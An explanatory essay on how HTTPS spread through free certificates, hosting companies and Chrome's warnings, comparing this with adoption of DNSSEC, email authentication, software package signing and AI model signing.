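HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, so that others on the same network can't read a password or alter a page on its way. It also lets the browser confirm that it has reached the real owner of the address. The site needs a certificate for this, a signed statement from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls an address. Before 2015, site owners still had to get certificates manually, as online merchants had in the early 2000s. A certificate could cost hundreds of dollars a year, and owners had to repeat much of the work every year or two to renew it. If they forgot, visitors saw a full-page error. Owners also had to stop pages from loading images or scripts over plain HTTP, because browsers may block them and break the page.

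Most small sites faced a further obstacle because their owners rent space from a hosting company that keeps many sites on one machine. The company has at least as much control over encryption as the site's owner, and *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?* (Aertsen, 2016) gives several reasons why it might not provide HTTPS. Each customer needed a separate certificate, customers came and went, profit margins were thin, and the company could reserve HTTPS for its more expensive packages. Windows XP's built-in browser couldn't handle several certificates at one internet address, and Microsoft supported XP until April 2014.

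The price of certificates was only part of the problem. StartCom, a certificate authority, was already giving them away, though it charged customers to cancel one.

### A steep climb and a long plateau

For more than a decade, Google has published the share of Chrome's page loads that use HTTPS. That share rose from around 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has barely moved since, according to *HTTPS by default* (2025) by Thompson, Acer and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security.

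| Date | What happened | HTTPS share of Chrome page loads |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic certificate authority, opens to the public | 30–45% |
| January to September 2016 | Automattic (the owner of WordPress.com), OVH and Shopify get certificates for their customers in bulk | By October, 42% on Android and 60% on Macs |
| Early 2017 | Chrome marks HTTP pages that collect passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | Over half on desktop computers |
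| October 2017 | Chrome extends the label to HTTP pages where people type anything, and to all HTTP pages in its private browsing mode | 64% on Android, over 75% on Macs |
| 2018 | Chrome labels every HTTP page | Still rising, to 95–99% around 2020 |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks permission before it opens a public HTTP site | Little changed since 2020 |

Google's search engine began to favour HTTPS sites in 2014, before any of these events. Google called this "a very lightweight signal", according to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, with data to February 2017).

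Encryption figures from different sources may not be comparable, because they may be counted differently. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who search Google for cats and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so only one page load in ten is encrypted. The other returns to Google's encrypted results page after each one, so half are. ISRG (2019), the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, put the global share at just over 80% four years after its first certificates, up from 39%. That is well below Chrome's figure for about a year later, and different ways of counting may explain part of the gap.

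### What rose before the labels

Much of the growth in HTTPS use came before Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages as not secure. Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS use on desktop computers rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016. The number of top websites that used HTTPS by default doubled between early 2016 and early 2017.

Many large sites had switched to HTTPS after the public learned how widely governments and others were spying on web traffic and tampering with it. Google, Facebook and Apple's iCloud were among the first. One decision by a site that large changes a noticeable share of everyone's browsing. The White House also ordered US federal websites to adopt HTTPS. Like the card networks' contracts with merchants, that order fits the view that rules drive adoption, but government sites are a small part of the web.

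The effect of search ranking is harder to judge. Google's ranking signal for HTTPS came early enough that it could have contributed, but Google described it as weak and none of these researchers measured its effect. Site owners worried about how switching to HTTPS would affect their search rankings. Justia (2017), reporting on a talk at a Google conference, said that CNET, a technology news site, had feared HTTPS would reduce its speed, search traffic and advertising rates, but found that all three improved. One company's experience can't show that the ranking signal caused the improvement.

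Browsers may still have contributed to the growth. Emily Schechter, a Chrome product manager (not the Schechter who co-wrote the tipping-point model), wrote in *Say “yes” to HTTPS* (2017) that Google had announced in 2016 its plan to label all HTTP sites. Site owners who read the announcement had a reason to switch to HTTPS before any label appeared. Browsers had also begun to restrict some web features to HTTPS sites. The labels can't explain the growth of 2014 and 2015, but the announcement might explain some of the growth of late 2016.

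### Who got the first free certificates

Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated their issue and renewal. A program on the server requests the certificate, proves that it controls the address, and renews the certificate before its 90-day term ends. The hosting company still has to set the program up and learn how it works. Aertsen thought the automation mattered more than the price.

Aertsen studied Let's Encrypt's first year, from September 2015 to September 2016. Let's Encrypt publishes every certificate it issues in public logs, so he could list all the domains (names such as example.org) that had one. He then used internet address records to identify the company hosting each domain.

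By September 2016 about 4.4 million domains had a certificate, roughly 2% of all known domains. Hosting companies accounted for 68% of them, and another 29% could not be classified. More than 90% of the domains at hosting companies were on shared machines, the part of the market expected to invest least in encryption. Three companies accounted for 47% of all domains with certificates: Automattic for 22%, OVH for 19% and Shopify for 6%. Automattic's share had been more than 63% in January 2016.

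Aertsen judged that most of these customers would not otherwise have offered their visitors encryption. They didn't need to know what a certificate was, because WordPress.com's owner decided for them. The tool was also spreading without big intermediaries, though it reached far fewer sites that way. About 14,000 organisations had at least one certified domain, and 12,000 of them had 50 or fewer. More than 70% of the names with a certificate still had one a year later, a high figure for something people could try for free.

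He counted certificates issued, not certificates in use. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Die Welt* and *Le Monde* all had at least one from Let's Encrypt, but their main sites either used another authority's certificate or didn't use HTTPS at all. Encrypting 2% of domains, most of them small, can't explain a ten-point rise in the encrypted share of page loads in the same year. Larger sites probably produced most of that rise, while the hosting companies brought encryption to sites that account for few page loads.

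Let's Encrypt became much more important later. By January 2019 it had issued certificates for 223 million domain names and had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019, *Let's Encrypt*). By then, web server software, large hosting platforms and content delivery networks (companies that keep copies of sites around the world to speed them up) had built-in support for it.

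This success fits both the first and the second view. The hosting companies voluntarily adopted a good free tool because it removed costs they had always complained of, but their customers got encryption only because the companies had built it in. Let's Encrypt also depended on what Ozment and Schechter would call a subsidy. Sponsors paid its $2.9 million budget for 2017, and the browser Chrome was one of the largest of them.

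### Small sites

If warnings or search ranking had been the main influence, one might expect site owners to respond in much the same way whichever company hosted their sites. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) looked for differences by scanning the million most popular sites for HTTPS support on 31 August 2017. About 60% of the top 10,000 supported it, compared with 45% of the rest.

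Among the less popular sites, they found almost no connection between a site's age and whether it used HTTPS. They estimated age in three ways, partly by checking old copies and registration records of 200 sites by hand. This counts against the idea that encryption spread mainly because new sites replaced old ones. The factors that did matter were the cost of a certificate and whether the hosting company provided HTTPS free and automatically. The researchers advised campaigners to concentrate on certificate authorities and hosting companies that did not yet do so.

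This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect owners who care about security choosing hosting companies that offer encryption. But that seems unlikely to explain much of the difference for personal blogs and small shops, whose owners mostly choose a host on price.

### Japan and everywhere else

Chrome, Google's search ranking and Let's Encrypt were available almost everywhere on the same terms, but use of web encryption varied widely between countries. Felt and colleagues found in February 2017 that East Asian countries were far behind the rest of the world. Poverty didn't explain the gap, since India was slightly ahead of Germany.

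Between October 2016 and October 2017, Japan's HTTPS share on Windows rose from 31% to 55%. Schechter credits several large sites that made major progress that year, including Rakuten, Yahoo Japan, Cookpad and Ameblo. Rakuten, an online shopping company, started with the sites that supplied images and video to its other sites, because an encrypted page needs encrypted images. It had moved 80% of its sites to HTTPS by April 2017. Chrome had introduced its first label only a few months earlier, so Rakuten had probably begun before the label appeared.

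| Country | October 2016 | October 2017 | Gain in percentage points | Share of unencrypted page loads that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31% | 55% | 24 | 35% |
| Brazil | 50% | 66% | 16 | 32% |
| United States | 59% | 73% | 14 | 34% |

In all three countries, about a third of the unencrypted traffic disappeared within the year. Japan's gain was larger in percentage points because it had far more unencrypted traffic to begin with. A worldwide cause, such as free certificates or pressure from browsers, would produce this pattern, but it could also be a coincidence, because Google chose which countries to mention. A worldwide cause can't explain why Japan started so far behind, which must have had more to do with the decisions of a few big Japanese companies.

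### Writing to site owners

Google could have just told people that something was wrong. In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues tested this on sites that already used HTTPS but had set it up badly. Google's web crawler had found millions of these sites. The researchers picked four faults: an outdated encryption protocol, outdated encryption methods, an incomplete set of certificates, and a certificate about to expire.

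For each fault, the researchers randomly assigned sites to groups of 1,000. One group received nothing, and the others each received a different version of an email that explained the problem and how to fix it. Google sent some of the emails through a service that site owners sign up for, and the University of California, Berkeley, sent others using the contact details in public registration records. The researchers also varied the language, the subject line, and whether the text stressed the danger to visitors or the technical details. They then checked the sites every day for 56 days.

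The emails helped a little. For the faults where they had a clear effect, sites that received one were about 1.25 to 1.56 times as likely to fix the problem. But few sites fixed anything without an email, so the groups differed by less than ten percentage points. Excluding expiring certificates, which most owners renewed without a reminder, between 7% and 34% of the notified sites had fixed the fault by the end. Google translated the messages into 39 languages, but neither the translation nor the wording made a measurable difference.

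Some owners never saw the message, since recipients opened only about 60% of Google's emails. Others disagreed with the advice, because modern settings can shut out visitors with old devices. Fix rates again varied widely by hosting company. Cloudflare fixed all 30 of its sampled sites that had incomplete certificates, while at GoDaddy fewer than one in ten sites with an outdated protocol were fixed.

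The same researchers ran a second test in March 2018. Chrome and Firefox had announced that they would stop trusting certificates from Symantec after finding serious problems with how the company issued them. From April, visitors to the affected sites would see a full-screen warning. Zeng and colleagues emailed 665 of these sites and left 50 alone. The emails made no detectable difference, but about 90% of all the sites had replaced their certificates after 40 days. Between 30% and 40% had done so in the few days before the emails went out.

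This is good, though limited, evidence that a browser's deadline works better than advice. Nobody assigned the deadline at random, and it came with a large publicity campaign. The control group of 50 was too small to reveal a modest effect. The owners also already had HTTPS and risked losing nearly all their visitors, whereas owners of HTTP sites with a small grey label risked very little. The Symantec case therefore shows how much influence a browser has when it blocks a site, but not that the "Not secure" labels had as much.

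### What nobody can separate

No study has isolated the effect of Chrome's warning labels. Chrome showed them to all its users, so there was no comparison group of unlabelled HTTP sites. An experiment would have had to label HTTP sites at random, which would have misled visitors to the unlabelled ones. By 2018, when Chrome began labelling every HTTP page, Let's Encrypt was growing quickly and hosting companies were switching on HTTPS for their customers, so the rise in HTTPS use after that date had at least three plausible causes.

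Google was also behind several of these causes. It ran the search engine that favoured HTTPS, made the browser that labelled HTTP, helped to pay for Let's Encrypt and encrypted its own very popular sites. Its staff did much of the research too, though they published the weak results of their emails. Attributing the whole rise to browser warnings, the most visible of Google's actions, leaves out its other actions and those of WordPress.com and Rakuten.

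At each stage, Chrome was only as strict as the existing level of HTTPS adoption allowed. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that when much of the web still used HTTP, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the web for its users. A browser that blocked HTTP sites in 2015 would have blocked more than half of all page loads, and its users would have moved to another browser. Other causes therefore had to bring HTTPS to about half of page loads before browsers could do much, and the tougher warnings followed. Anyone who refuses unsigned email before most people sign theirs faces the same difficulty.

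Once HTTPS was common, browsers could enforce it because they make the connection to a website and can refuse to do so. A site that didn't comply would lose visitors at once. Browsers never used this kind of power over advertisers to enforce Do Not Track.

### Chrome's warning before every public HTTP site

The plateau after 2020 suggests that free certificates, labels and search ranking had already had most of their effect. Thompson and colleagues argued that the remaining few per cent still mattered, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to send someone to a malicious page. Labels did not prevent this, because they appear only after the browser has connected. People often overlook them, and they never appear when an HTTP address instantly forwards the visitor to an HTTPS one.

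In 2022 Chrome introduced an optional setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", which tries HTTPS first and asks the user before falling back to HTTP. Very few people turn on such settings. Firefox had offered a similar mode since 2020, and fewer than 1% of users turned it on. In March 2025 Mozilla switched on a gentler version for everyone, which tries HTTPS and falls back to HTTP without asking if that fails. Mozilla estimates that this raised encrypted requests by at least 1.5%, without any changes to websites.

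After a trial, Google chose to keep the warning and make it the default. In Chrome 141, released in 2025, it turned the setting on for a small percentage of users to measure how often it would interrupt them. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Warnings were this rare because Chrome doesn't repeat them for sites the user visits regularly. In April 2026 Google planned to extend the warning to the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection, and on 21 October it announced that the warning was on for everyone. Google says no other browser had done this by default for all users (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*). People can still click through to the site or turn the setting off.

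Early figures show that warnings are less frequent in the full release than they were in the trial. Nearly 95% of desktop users see none in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Some sites may have moved to HTTPS in the meantime. Before the release, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that for many of them the change was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention." Many were using HTTP only to forward people to an encrypted page, which nobody had noticed because the forwarding was invisible. For companies like these, a warning may work mainly by drawing attention to a forgotten task.

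Most of what remains unencrypted is on local networks, including home routers, office intranets and other devices. Many routers use the address 192.168.0.1, so it has no single owner for a certificate authority to verify.

| System | HTTPS share of all page loads in Chrome | Share without local networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 84% | Nearly 97% |
| Windows | 95% | 98% |
| Mac and Android | – | Over 99% |

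Mozilla's figures for Firefox are similar. Before the 2025 change, 7.9% of page loads stayed on HTTP, of which 5.5 percentage points were on local networks and 2.4 on the public web.

Chrome exempts local addresses from the new warning. An attacker would have to be on the same network to exploit them, and a warning would be useless to an owner who can't get a trusted certificate. So part of the plateau is a technical problem that pressure from browsers can't solve. Makers of home devices often had to keep their set-up pages on HTTP, because browsers stopped encrypted pages from contacting unencrypted devices. Google has partly solved this problem by letting encrypted pages in Chrome contact those devices if the user gives permission.

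### The March 2027 deadline

On 3 December 2026 Google set another deadline. From 15 March 2027, it plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a common form of digital signature. Certificate authorities use their keys to sign websites' certificates. Any site whose certificate depends on one of these P-256 keys will need a new certificate, or Chrome will show its visitors a full-page warning. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes this change as part of an accelerated move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

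Site owners have 102 days to replace the affected certificates. Symantec's customers had more than six months, and about one in ten of the sites that Zeng and colleagues followed still missed the deadline or came close to it. Google has contacted all the certificate authorities with affected keys, and they or the hosting companies can replace many certificates without the owner's help. Aertsen predicted in 2016 that automatic renewal might one day speed up such changes. The owners most at risk are those who installed a certificate by hand and have nobody watching for announcements.

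One company has made this decision for every public website. A site owner who thinks the date is too early can complain, but can't realistically give up Chrome's users. According to the fourth view, nobody should have this power. The counter-argument is that a slow, negotiated change would leave everyone relying on the old keys for longer, and that the emails of 2017 and 2018 show that polite requests achieve little.

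In the notice, Google also "strongly" encourages site owners to replace P-256 in their own servers' keys and to adopt a new way of agreeing on encryption keys that resists quantum computers, but it attaches no deadline or warning to either request. If the Symantec case is a good guide, nearly all sites will have changed their certificates by the spring of 2027, but far fewer will have followed this advice.

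## Why some signatures are checked and others ignored

Browsers check the signature on a website's certificate whenever they open an encrypted page. Free tools also let people sign domain names, emails, software packages and AI models, but in some of these systems few people sign, and in others many sign but hardly anyone checks.

One explanation is that signatures matter when the receiving company rejects unsigned material or at least penalizes it. Web encryption fits this, since Chrome first labelled sites without HTTPS and now shows a warning before opening them. The other four systems are a good test of this idea because the companies in the middle have treated unsigned material very differently.

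### Domain names

The domain name system, or DNS, turns a name such as www.example.com into the numerical address of a machine. In 1990 a researcher reported that attackers could plant false addresses in DNS and send people to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, which became a proposed standard in 1997, adds signatures that expose forged addresses.

The signatures form a chain of trust. The operator of the root, the top level of the system, signs the key for .com. The registry that runs .com signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs the address of www.example.com. A program that knows the root's key can therefore check every step down to the address. It also learns from .com whether example.com signs its records, as Ozment and Schechter explain, so an attacker can't get a forgery accepted by leaving off the signature, as one could with Bob and Alice's email.

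The people who have to pay for DNSSEC gain little from it. One study found that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needs, and Olaf Kolkman, who co-chaired the standards group for DNS extensions, saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries. Registrars, which sell names to the public, compete mostly on price and waited for customers to ask for DNSSEC. Customers had little reason to ask, because a signature protects a visitor only if someone checks it during the lookup.

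DNSSEC checks happen on a resolver, a server that looks up names for many people and usually belongs to their internet provider. The browser can't normally tell whether the resolver checked anything. Geoff Huston argues that this is why DNSSEC has done so badly, in *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific. The browser therefore has to verify the website itself, which it already does through HTTPS. Once it has confirmed that it reached the right site, it has little need to know that the address was genuine.

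A later standard called DANE would have given browsers a reason to check DNS signatures. It lets a website publish its HTTPS key in its signed DNS records, so a browser could trust the key without a certificate authority. But by then certificates were too well established for the change to seem worth making, and browsers don't support DANE.

Signing can also do harm. A resolver that checks signatures accepts an unsigned name as usual, but refuses a signed name if its owner has made a mistake with the keys. Everyone who uses such a resolver then loses access to the site until somebody corrects the error and the old record expires. Owners who never sign don't run this risk.

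### Who signs domain names and who checks them

People often confuse two measures of DNSSEC adoption. In 2025, about 36% of users' lookups went through a resolver that checks signatures, but only about 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures, according to Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen in APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). As CircleID notes, the 36% mostly reflects choices by internet providers, while the 7% reflects those of domain owners.

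About 92% of top-level domains had DNSSEC signatures in 2023, but only 4.3% of the names under .com did, according to APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023). Whisper Security counted 209 million names under .com and other generic domains in December 2025 and found signatures on 4.7%. Among the most popular sites, the share was 12.6%. In 2024, the most heavily used names of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple were all unsigned.

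Huston estimated that signatures were checked on roughly 1% of lookups in 2024, when about a third of users had a resolver that checked them and 3.2% of lookups were for signed names. The same calculation with newer numbers gives 3 or 4%, because Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, put the share of lookups for signed names at 9.9% in the third quarter of 2026. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which reports the figure, warns that part of the recent rise may come from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers. By Cloudflare's stricter measure, which counts only lookups validated end to end, the share was 0.57%.

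Signature checking could even become less common. According to APNIC (2025), some providers have checked signatures for more than a decade and others are just starting, but a few, including some in Romania, Portugal and South Africa, have been turning the checks off.

### The Dutch discount

A few countries have done much better than .com. More than half of all names under the Dutch, Swedish, Czech and Norwegian domains were signed by around 2019, according to *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion* by SIDN, which runs the Dutch domain, .nl. All four registries had offered registrars a lower price for signed names.

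Norway's registry gave registrars 10% off the annual fee for any name that stayed signed for a year. It also paid for a two-day training course and changed its contract so that registrars could sign names without asking each customer. In September 2018, ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of Norway's signed names. Most of their customers probably never knew their names were signed, much like the owners of WordPress.com sites who got free certificates.

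The Dutch discount also increased the number of signed names under .com and .eu when the hosting company TransIP switched on signing to earn it. The Dutch internet provider KPN turned on signature checks for all its customers at once, which covered 30 to 40% of Dutch internet users.

But subsidies have limits. By the end of 2022, the Dutch share was growing by only one or two percentage points a year and SIDN had begun to reduce the rebate, according to its *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security*. Edward Lewis, a DNS researcher, noted in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024) that discounts and free, open-source software had not made DNSSEC worthwhile for most of the world, and suspected that DNSSEC's design was partly to blame.

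Jantzen and Thomassen think the remaining obstacle is the manual work. An owner who wants DNSSEC often has to pass keys between different companies, and do it again whenever the keys change. Several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, now collect new keys automatically. The .com registry, which has 42% of the world's domain names, needs approval from ICANN, the body that oversees generic domains, before it can do the same. ICANN's approval could therefore make DNSSEC easier for a very large number of people. However, Let's Encrypt had another advantage besides easy renewal, which is that browsers check the certificates it gives site owners.

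Since 15 March 2026, certificate authorities have had to check a domain's DNSSEC signatures, if it has them, before issuing a certificate. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick an authority with a forged DNS answer and get a certificate for somebody else's site. Certificate authorities and browser makers passed the rule, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025), with no votes against. Authorities hesitate to commit fully to such features until the forum's binding rules include them, according to Feisty Duck's *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*. Unsigned domains still get certificates as before, so the rule rewards signing a little but doesn't penalise anyone who doesn't sign. If adoption depends on penalties, the rule should do little to increase the number of signed domains.

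### Email

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email. Three free standards help a receiver to spot the fakes, using records that the owner of a domain publishes in DNS:

- SPF lists the servers that may send mail for the domain.
- DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the receiver checks against a published key.
- DMARC connects the other two to the domain in the "From" line. It also tells receivers what to do with messages that fail both checks: nothing ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

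Only DKIM is a signing scheme in the strict sense, but mail companies treat the three as a package. A "reject" policy gives Bob the information he lacked, because it means that Alice's domain authenticates all its mail and he can safely refuse any unauthenticated mail that claims to come from it. DMARC publishes the policy in ordinary DNS records, which need not be signed, so an attacker who can forge DNS answers might still hide it.

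Setting up the records is easy, but enforcing a strict policy takes some work. A company may send mail through a newsletter service, an invoicing program and a help desk, and if it forgets one of them, a "reject" policy can block the company's own messages. Most of the benefit goes to the people who would have received the fakes, the brands that criminals imitate, and the mail provider, which has less spam to deal with.

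Adoption grew slowly for years without any strong push. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2023), a study of 12 million domains, found SPF records on only 56.5% of them, though SPF is the oldest and simplest of the three. Gmail began to push in 2022 by requiring some form of authentication on all mail sent to its users. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that Gmail users were receiving 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. That figure doesn't measure adoption alone, because messages that Gmail blocks also count towards the fall, even if their senders changed nothing.

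### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

In October 2023 Google announced stricter rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, and Yahoo joined in. From February 2024 these senders needed both SPF and DKIM, a DMARC record and an easy way to unsubscribe. Google phased in the penalties, starting with temporary errors on a small share of the offending mail, and said it would begin rejecting some of that mail in April, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. It stepped up enforcement in November 2025. Anyone who crosses the threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

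Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that, by Google's count, Gmail users got 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. Valimail sells email authentication and Google is reporting on its own policy, but outside measurements support the claim that senders changed their behaviour. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* tracks the DNS records of the million most popular domains and shows a visible jump in the number publishing a DMARC policy when the rules came in.

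Google accepts a DMARC policy of "none", which requests no action against forgeries. In July 2026, 458,467 of Berezin's domains had a DMARC record, but only 46.9% of those fully enforced "quarantine" or "reject", down slightly from the previous month. Nearly a fifth of all the records consisted of the same minimal text, with or without a final semicolon. It sets the policy to "none" and doesn't request the reports that would help the owner find forgotten senders. Berezin thinks people copied it to satisfy a checklist and never looked at it again.

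| Source | Domains measured | Publish DMARC | Ask receivers to quarantine or reject, as a share of publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin, July 2026 | The top million | About 46% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC (2026) | The top 1.8 million | 52% | 44% |
| Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58% | 64% |

EasyDMARC is a vendor, and Chenard runs an email security company, but their figures are much like Berezin's. More popular domains do better, and a large share of owners stop at the minimum.

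Google's penalties may explain why. A message that fails authentication can go to spam or be refused, but Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists a much milder consequence for a missing DMARC record: the sender can't get help with delivery problems. The same page includes an error code for slowing down mail from domains without a record, so the penalty may be harsher in practice. A policy of "none" carries no penalty. Microsoft introduced similar requirements in 2025, and Valimail thinks many companies use "none" because it was enough for all three mail providers.

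The US government set a stricter requirement in 2017, when it ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC and move to "reject" within a year. The share of agencies using DMARC rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). Agencies can't easily ignore an order from their own government, so this doesn't show that Gmail could have demanded "reject" from every company. Strict policies also tend to break mailing lists, which resend messages from their own servers.

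Rules like these may be harder on small operators. In 2016 about 45% of the popular domains that receive mail ran their own mail server, and by July 2026 only 22% did. Google and Microsoft now receive the mail for almost 39% of these domains. The decline began long before the 2024 rules, but Berezin argues that getting mail accepted from an independent server becomes harder as the big companies set the terms. A reader who runs a mail server for family replied that Google already treated its messages as spam, and that a stricter DMARC policy might make things worse. Gmail's rules have probably done more for authentication than twenty years of advice, but the objection that no company should have this kind of power is reasonable here too.

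### Software packages

PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, used to let developers upload a PGP signature with each release. PGP is an old system in which each person has to create, publish, protect and replace a long-lived key. PyPI did not require signatures, and its standard installer didn't check them. In 2016 only about 4% of projects listed one, according to a study cited in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024). The paper's own tests found that about half of PyPI's signatures had something wrong with them. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in 2023.

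Maven Central, the main registry for Java, also uses PGP but rejects unsigned packages, and nearly all its packages are signed. Only 68.5% of these signatures passed Schorlemmer and colleagues' checks, which fail a signature if, for example, the key has expired, the owner has withdrawn it or nobody can find it. An installer that required a valid signature would have rejected almost a third of them. Few Java projects can have required valid signatures, because somebody would then have had to fix the ones that failed.

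Every signature on Docker Hub, a registry for ready-to-run software, was valid, because a service run alongside the registry manages the keys. Schorlemmer and colleagues concluded that a registry's rules affect how many people sign, and good tools affect how well they do it. New official standards and news of major attacks had no visible effect on the number or quality of signatures. The researchers were comparing different communities of developers, so they had to assume these would behave alike under the same rules.

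Sigstore, the newer system, removes the long-lived key. When a project's automated build service publishes a release, it proves its identity to Sigstore and gets a short-lived certificate that names the code repository, the build instructions and the branch or version they came from. npm has supported this since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). A project that uses the registries' "trusted publishing" feature gets the signed record almost automatically.

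*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages it sampled had at least one release with a signed record of origin. The samples favour packages that publish often, usually by automation, so the proportion across all packages is probably much lower. The April 2026 audit found such records on six of npm's fifty most-downloaded packages, which gives a better idea of what an ordinary project installs.

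Maven Central also accepts Sigstore signatures, which are easier to use but not required, and only 0.1% of the releases in Santos-Grueiro's samples had one. Nearly all releases on the registry have the more awkward signature that its rules require.

### Why installers let unsigned packages through

Very little software requires these records when it installs a package. NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET packages, has added its own signature to packages since 2019, but installers don't enforce it by default. pnpm's trustPolicy setting, which checks for weakened evidence of a package's origin, is still off by default. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. That count excludes private projects, but it is still tiny compared with the number of people who use npm packages.

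The policy also blocks legitimate software. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of the failures came from semver 6.3.1, a security fix that its maintainers had published by hand for people on an older version. Almost a thousand repositories have made an exception for that release. The policy blocked 7.6% of 997 recently updated packages. It compares each release with the strongest evidence that any earlier release carried, so a single release with a signed record can cause every later release without one to fail.

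The protection is also limited. Of the packages that attackers had taken over since April 2023, only 17.5% had earlier releases with stronger evidence, so the policy could not protect the rest. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The policy flagged 17 of the releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it with the access they already had. pnpm checks what kind of evidence a release carries but not whose it is, so a thief with a stolen account can often create the kind it accepts.

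Checking the signer's full identity would close that gap, but identities often change. If a certificate names the version being published, for example, every release appears to come from a new signer. Alerting on every identity change would have flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases, and people would soon stop reading the alerts.

By contrast, waiting a day before installing anything new kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. On this evidence, pnpm was right to make the wait its default and leave the signature check optional.

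### AI models

OpenSSF Model Signing applies the same approach to AI models. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a single record and signs it. Anyone who downloads the model can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the record. The publisher can use a Sigstore certificate or its own key. NVIDIA uses the scheme for models in its catalogue. Because NVIDIA both publishes the models and runs the catalogue, it can sign them without persuading anyone else. The signature helps customers only if they or their software check it.

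Hugging Face has a much harder job, because it hosts models from anybody. When Schorlemmer and colleagues examined it, the site had no stated position on signing, few publishers signed, and only 20.2% of the signatures were good. Developers could sign individual changes to a model's files, but not the finished model. One model could mix signed and unsigned changes, so a valid signature on the latest change did not mean that all the earlier ones were signed.

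Checking signatures would work very well against an attacker who broke into a publisher's account, or into the hub itself, and replaced a model's files. The new files would not match the signature, and the attacker couldn't make a new one without the publisher's signing identity. Checking would do less against impostors. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter came from a different account, which could have signed its files in its own name. Only people who knew to expect OpenAI's signature would have noticed the problem, unless the hub displayed the signer's name prominently or refused to host a model that claimed to be OpenAI's without OpenAI's signature.

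Two other limits are more specific to AI. People often run a version of a model that someone other than its publisher has compressed, and the original signature doesn't match the altered files. Whoever compressed it would have to sign the new version and point back to the original. A signature also shows only who published a model, so it will still be valid if the publisher trained the model badly or hid something in it.

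### Does rejection explain the difference?

| What people sign | How the receiving side treats it if unsigned | Signing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names (all) | Accepts it | About 7% of domains in 2025 | 36% of user lookups pass through a resolver that checks |
| Domain names under .nl | Accepts it, but registrars paid less for signed names | More than half | One provider alone covers 30–40% of Dutch users |
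| Bulk email to Gmail | Delays it, refuses it or sends it to spam | 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024 | Gmail checks incoming mail |
| Java packages (PGP) | The registry refuses it | Nearly all, but almost a third of signatures fail a check | No good count |
| npm packages (Sigstore) | Accepts it by default | 43% in samples that favour frequent publishers | 4,516 public repositories use pnpm's check |
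| Models on Hugging Face | Accepted it when last studied | Few, and mostly faulty | No good count |

The best evidence that rejection matters comes from comparing required and optional measures within one system, where the companies and users stay the same. Gmail rejects mail that fails authentication but accepts a DMARC policy of "none", so bulk senders authenticate their mail and many leave the policy at "none". Developers publishing to Maven Central use PGP signatures, which are required, rather than Sigstore signatures, which are optional.

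The Dutch domain is the clearest exception. Nobody refused unsigned names there, yet more than half of the names were signed. The registry that sells the names gave a discount for signed ones, which works rather like a surcharge on unsigned ones. So the pressure to sign doesn't have to come from those who check signatures, but it has to reach someone who can sign in bulk and make signing worthwhile for them.

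Receivers don't have to reject everything unsigned if they can tell who should have signed. DNSSEC's chain of trust and a DMARC policy of "reject" both provide this information, but pnpm's policy has to infer it from a package's history, sometimes incorrectly.

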